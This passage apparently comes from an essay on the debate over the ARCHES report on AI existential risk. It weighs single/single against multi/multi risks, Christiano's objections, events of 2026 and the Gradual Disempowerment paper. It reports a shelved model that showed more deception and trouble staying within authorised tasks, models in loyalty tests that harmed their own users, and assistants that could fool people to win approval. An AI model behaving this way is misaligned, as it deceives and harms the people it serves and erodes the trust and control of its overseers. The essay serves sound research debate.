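Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, sided with Krueger on this point. He estimated a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI that isn't trying to help its users (a failure of intent alignment), assuming that people who prioritise the long-term future did nothing extra to prevent it. He said the 10 percent came from the possibility that incentives would not be enough. His estimate is weak evidence, since he noted that other people's ranged from under 1 percent to 80 percent.

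Shah found the arguments about multi/multi risks reasonably compelling and was inclined to think these risks about as likely as single/single failures to cause extinction. Critch thought them far more likely. Shah disagreed because governments, regulators and national security agencies already try to prevent disasters that involve many parties, especially ones that could kill everyone.

Krueger doubted that those institutions could keep up with rapid technological change, and pointed out that they were failing on climate change. Shah answered that American institutions provided roads, water and electricity, taught children to read, and had avoided nuclear war. Compared with that, he thought, deepfakes and facial recognition were "small potatoes". Krueger also raised the thought experiment about people who suddenly become much smarter. Shah conceded that almost all his reasons for optimism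 assumed no jump that large, though they didn't require progress to stay at its current pace.

Even if the two risks are equally large, a newcomer may do more good in the field with fewer people. Shah estimated that intent alignment received 10 to 100 times as much effort as governance and multi/multi problems within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. Suppose that 100 people work on intent alignment and 10 on multi/multi problems, and that doubling either group would reduce the risk it works on by the same amount. One more person would add 10 percent to the smaller group but 1 percent to the larger one, and so would reduce risk about ten times as much by joining the smaller group.

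That advantage disappears if multi/multi work is ten times harder to make progress on, and Shah did think it was harder. Intent alignment is a single technical problem, whereas multi/multi risks involve politics, economics and military strategy. He also noted that people had usually handled such risks through laws and institutions, without much technical research. He ended up unsure which area to recommend to people with a computer science background, but would send most others towards governance.

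Critch was closer to this view than his scores suggest. He told the Future of Life Institute that if humanity survived the next 60 years with AI, it would be because people who cared about existential risk entered the institutions that govern AI, or because people already there came to care about it. His review explains that computer scientists can help by developing the methods companies would need to comply with new rules. A company can more easily use the excuse that nobody knows how to comply if those methods are ten years away than if they are one year away, and the excuse is much harder to maintain if researchers have already published them.

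Daniel Filan, another researcher who commented on the review, objected that people's demands on companies are not reliably good. Established firms can capture their regulator and use the rules to keep competitors out. Critch replied that he valued the European Union's data protection law because it got governments started on deciding what companies may design their systems to do, not because every public demand is wise. This is a fair defence of that law, but researchers still have to work out which future demands deserve their help.

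### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, whose definition of intent alignment Critch had praised, wrote the most detailed reply to the review. He began with Critch's assumption that better safety methods only make companies release products sooner. Suppose a company will release a robot as soon as it is 99 percent reliable. A safety discovery might let the company sell the robot in 2027 instead of 2029, but customers would get the same reliability either way. Christiano thought companies weighed several qualities together. If the robot needs a certain combined score for reliability and speed, the same discovery could lead the company to sell a safer but slower robot.

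Critch answered that reliability dominates decisions about real-world technology so much that he could treat it as the only factor. That may be true of aircraft, but it describes AI software poorly, since companies have sold chatbots and coding agents at many levels of reliability and improved them after release.

Christiano also described a direct way for alignment to prevent catastrophe, which Critch's review had left out. AI systems might try to do things that nobody wants, which would be very bad if they were much more competent than people. This is less likely if developers can better control what their systems try to do. The review had listed only two uses for alignment, as a metaphor for governing AI worldwide and as a tool for a system that would police the world. Like Critch, Christiano opposed anyone taking over the world to make it safe, but he pointed out that aligned systems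 could instead help people negotiate and draft agreements.

He expected familiar institutions to handle many of the remaining problems if single/single alignment worked. Companies and governments could use aligned AI as they use employees today, and AI systems that represent individuals could deal with one another in markets or democracies. He wanted to know which of the remaining dangers technical research could address.

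Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's ability to get what they want doesn't make a society healthier, and might hasten its destruction. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start by being transparent, and fair and beneficial in ways outsiders can see. He thought that without those features, people would fight over what a system was doing and whom it favoured. He gave the largest share of his probability of existential failure, though not necessarily more than half, to causes other than misalignment between a system's goals and those of its users or creators.

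In the earlier example of ten users, if each faithful system takes an action that harms the group more than it helps its own user, making the systems more faithful does not prevent the harm. But the users could ask their systems to negotiate a limit on such actions and monitor one another, and trustworthy systems would be better at both. Christiano is right that single/single alignment makes such institutions easier to build, but Critch worries that the damage could come before anyone builds them.

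The commenter Sammy Martin gave a reason to do some technical work now. Experiments with AI systems in social dilemmas might show that they fail to coordinate in ways people don't, and a new regulation might then prevent the damage. Martin thought nobody could know in advance whether the rules that work for human institutions would be enough. Christiano agreed that this was an open question and said he was only trying to understand why Critch thought such work was so much more important, even before considering how few people did it.

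### The evidence of 2026

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

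Critch could count this in his favour. OpenAI, with a great deal of money at stake, tested its model for single/single failures, held it back and soon had a replacement. The delay also fits his view that a product has to reach a threshold before release. But OpenAI also said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing releases, so the threshold had risen. It is also unclear whether profit was the motive, since the company has to consider regulators and its staff's fear of losing control too.

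The same events support Krueger's view. Six years after ARCHES, one of the richest AI developers was still producing models that failed its own tests, and passing those tests rules out only the faults they can detect. In Li and Shi's loyalty tests, leading models also harmed the people they were supposed to represent. Todd writes in *What would actually reduce AI risk* that aligning superhuman systems and catching misaligned ones require "far more effort". He thinks the bottleneck is rapidly becoming engineering and operations, which money can help with.

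A more basic reason to doubt that the market will fully solve the problem is that customers reward systems that appear to do what they want. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential safety, explains that an advanced assistant trained on human approval could get higher scores by fooling people than by helping them. Customers put much less pressure on a company to fix faults they can't see, such as deception, than faults they can.

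On the whole, Critch was right that companies would work hard on single/single alignment, and Krueger was right that this would not be enough to solve it by the time powerful systems arrived. If so, incentives alone don't justify moving researchers away from single/single problems.

The other half of Critch's forecast, that problems without an owner would be neglected, has held up less consistently. Companies now study teams of agents because they sell such teams. His theory predicts this, since the work is mostly single/multi delegation, where one customer pays for the result. He had expected the neglect score for multi-agent reinforcement learning to fall to zero by 2030, and the score for accountability to fall only from 7 to 5.

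Work on problems that involve competing companies has moved more slowly. OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to superintelligence only at the end of November 2026. Shah could point out that an agreement among companies is governance rather than computer science. Yet the argument that followed the proposal was about a technical question, whether perplexity is a usable measure of what a model can do. Critch had something close to this in mind when he urged researchers to prepare methods before politicians needed them.

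### Who was already thinking about many systems

Interest in groups of AI systems has grown since 2020, but not all of that growth is due to ARCHES. In 2019, K. Eric Drexler had already proposed that advanced AI would first appear as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited resources. People could combine the services to outperform humans at a wide range of work without building a single all-purpose agent. Burden thinks that such a world would be safer, but that economic competition would eventually lead companies to build general agents.

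Also in 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who study AI governance, distinguished "structural" risks from accidents and misuse. A technology creates a structural risk when it changes people's circumstances in ways that make harm more likely, even if it works properly and nobody misuses it. In one of Dafoe's examples, AI that analyses satellite images and data from undersea sensors could help a country locate its enemy's nuclear weapons. Each side might then fear a surprise attack and have more reason to strike first.

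In his reply to Christiano, Critch called "structural risk" a helpful framing for his own worries and suggested applying it to the inside of an AI system as well as to the society around it. So Dafoe had at least some influence on Critch.

Jesse Clifton had also published a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems before ARCHES came out. He asked how such systems might bargain, make credible commitments and avoid carrying out threats. These are multi/multi problems, though he didn't call them that. Clifton's main concern was that conflict could cause enormous suffering, whereas Critch and Krueger considered only extinction.

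In December 2020 Dafoe and seven co-authors published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, on how AI can help people and machines find ways to cooperate. It groups the abilities needed for cooperation under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Neither Critch nor Krueger was an author. The paper appeared six months after ARCHES and has a lot in common with it, but parallel development better explains most of the resemblance, because the paper follows naturally from Dafoe's earlier work.

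### Where the influence is documented

Some later work draws directly on Critch and Krueger. Hammond and colleagues cite them in their 2025 classification of multi-agent risks. Critch's 2023 risk taxonomy, written with Russell, develops the ARCHES discussion of harms for which nobody is clearly responsible. Burden cites Critch's 2021 stories about automated companies among several sketches of how AI could lead to catastrophe without a sudden jump in ability.

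Burden's history also shows how selectively people took up the report's vocabulary. It cites ARCHES for its definition of "alignment", the word Critch and Krueger had found too narrow for their purposes. It takes "existential safety" from Critch's review, where he had widened the term from its narrow meaning in ARCHES to cover risks comparable to extinction in moral significance.

The same history suggests that research priorities had changed little by 2023. It describes four prominent directions:

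- Iterated amplification breaks a hard task into parts that humans can check.
- In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge.
- Interpretability examines the inside of a model.
- MIRI's work on embedded agency studies the mathematics of a machine that is part of the world it acts on.

None of these is mainly about several people who want different things. Burden does say that researchers had begun to take other dangers seriously, including misuse, nuclear instability and a decline in people's ability to deliberate. But by the chapter's estimate, the whole field of existential safety had only hundreds of people, so even a large shift in its interests would have involved few researchers.

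"Prepotent" has not become a standard term. Burden's example of the move from superintelligence towards concepts based on impact is transformative AI, and the official texts of 2025 and 2026 mostly use the term "loss of control". One reason may be that "prepotent" combines the size of a change with whether anyone can stop it, which people often want to discuss separately. The word is also unfamiliar and has to be explained every time.

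The term "multi/multi" caught on a little more, mostly among people discussing Critch's work. Christiano wrote of "multi/multi alignment", a phrase that Critch thought almost made no sense. Later researchers more often say "multi-agent", which doesn't indicate how many people the AI systems serve, so it doesn't distinguish a company running a thousand agents from a thousand companies running one each.

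The report's idea spread further than its terminology. A month after the interview, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* repeated the interview's central claim, that people could make self-driving cars and most other AI systems safe and "still go extinct from unanticipated externalities". This is good evidence that the idea influenced one reader. The report's influence on the field as a whole is hard to separate from the effect of companies deploying large numbers of agents.

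### Gradual disempowerment

The later work closest to the report's machine economy is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Krueger and three others published in January 2025. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
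2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more of these roles.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to look after them.
4. Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. Companies that run on AI can use their wealth to influence laws, for example, and a government that lives off their taxes has reason to protect them.
5. People eventually have too little influence left to reverse the process, and they may not survive it.

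A government that raises its money by taxing wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If most of its revenue comes from automated companies, it can neglect them and still pay its bills. It might go on caring for them out of habit, law or sympathy, but it would lose one financial incentive to do so. *Alignment is not all you need* makes the same point about economics, that humans have no leverage to ensure good treatment once AI generates all the wealth.

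This is similar to what ARCHES says about economic displacement, but Kulveit and colleagues go further. They give politics and culture as much attention as the economy, which helps answer the objection that governments would step in. They also count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe even if people survive. Bostrom would agree, but Critch and Krueger did not count it as one in 2020. Krueger is an author of both works, so the connection is probably not a coincidence, though he was one of six authors of the later paper and the others contributed their own ideas.

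Gradual disempowerment seriously challenges Christiano's hope that familiar institutions could manage a world of aligned systems, because each AI system might do what its owner asks while the institutions meant to protect everyone else lose their incentive to do so. His best reply would be that people can see this coming and use aligned AI to defend their interests while they still have votes, property and courts. This would work only if enough people acted early, when cheap goods and services make the change look attractive.

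Critch and Krueger have since moved in different directions. Critch's 2024 warning about "industrial dehumanization" is consistent with what he told Christiano, but he responded by working on AI for healthcare, hoping to strengthen industries that exist to care for people. This approach aims to change which parts of the economy grow, and it relies less on the technical research he recommended in 2020.

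In 2026 Krueger called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, which fits his earlier doubt that companies would solve alignment soon enough. A ban would also give people more time to work on multi/multi problems, so he no longer has to say which kind of failure is more likely. But countries could keep to a ban only if they could check that others were complying, which would require some of the multi-stakeholder work that ARCHES proposed.
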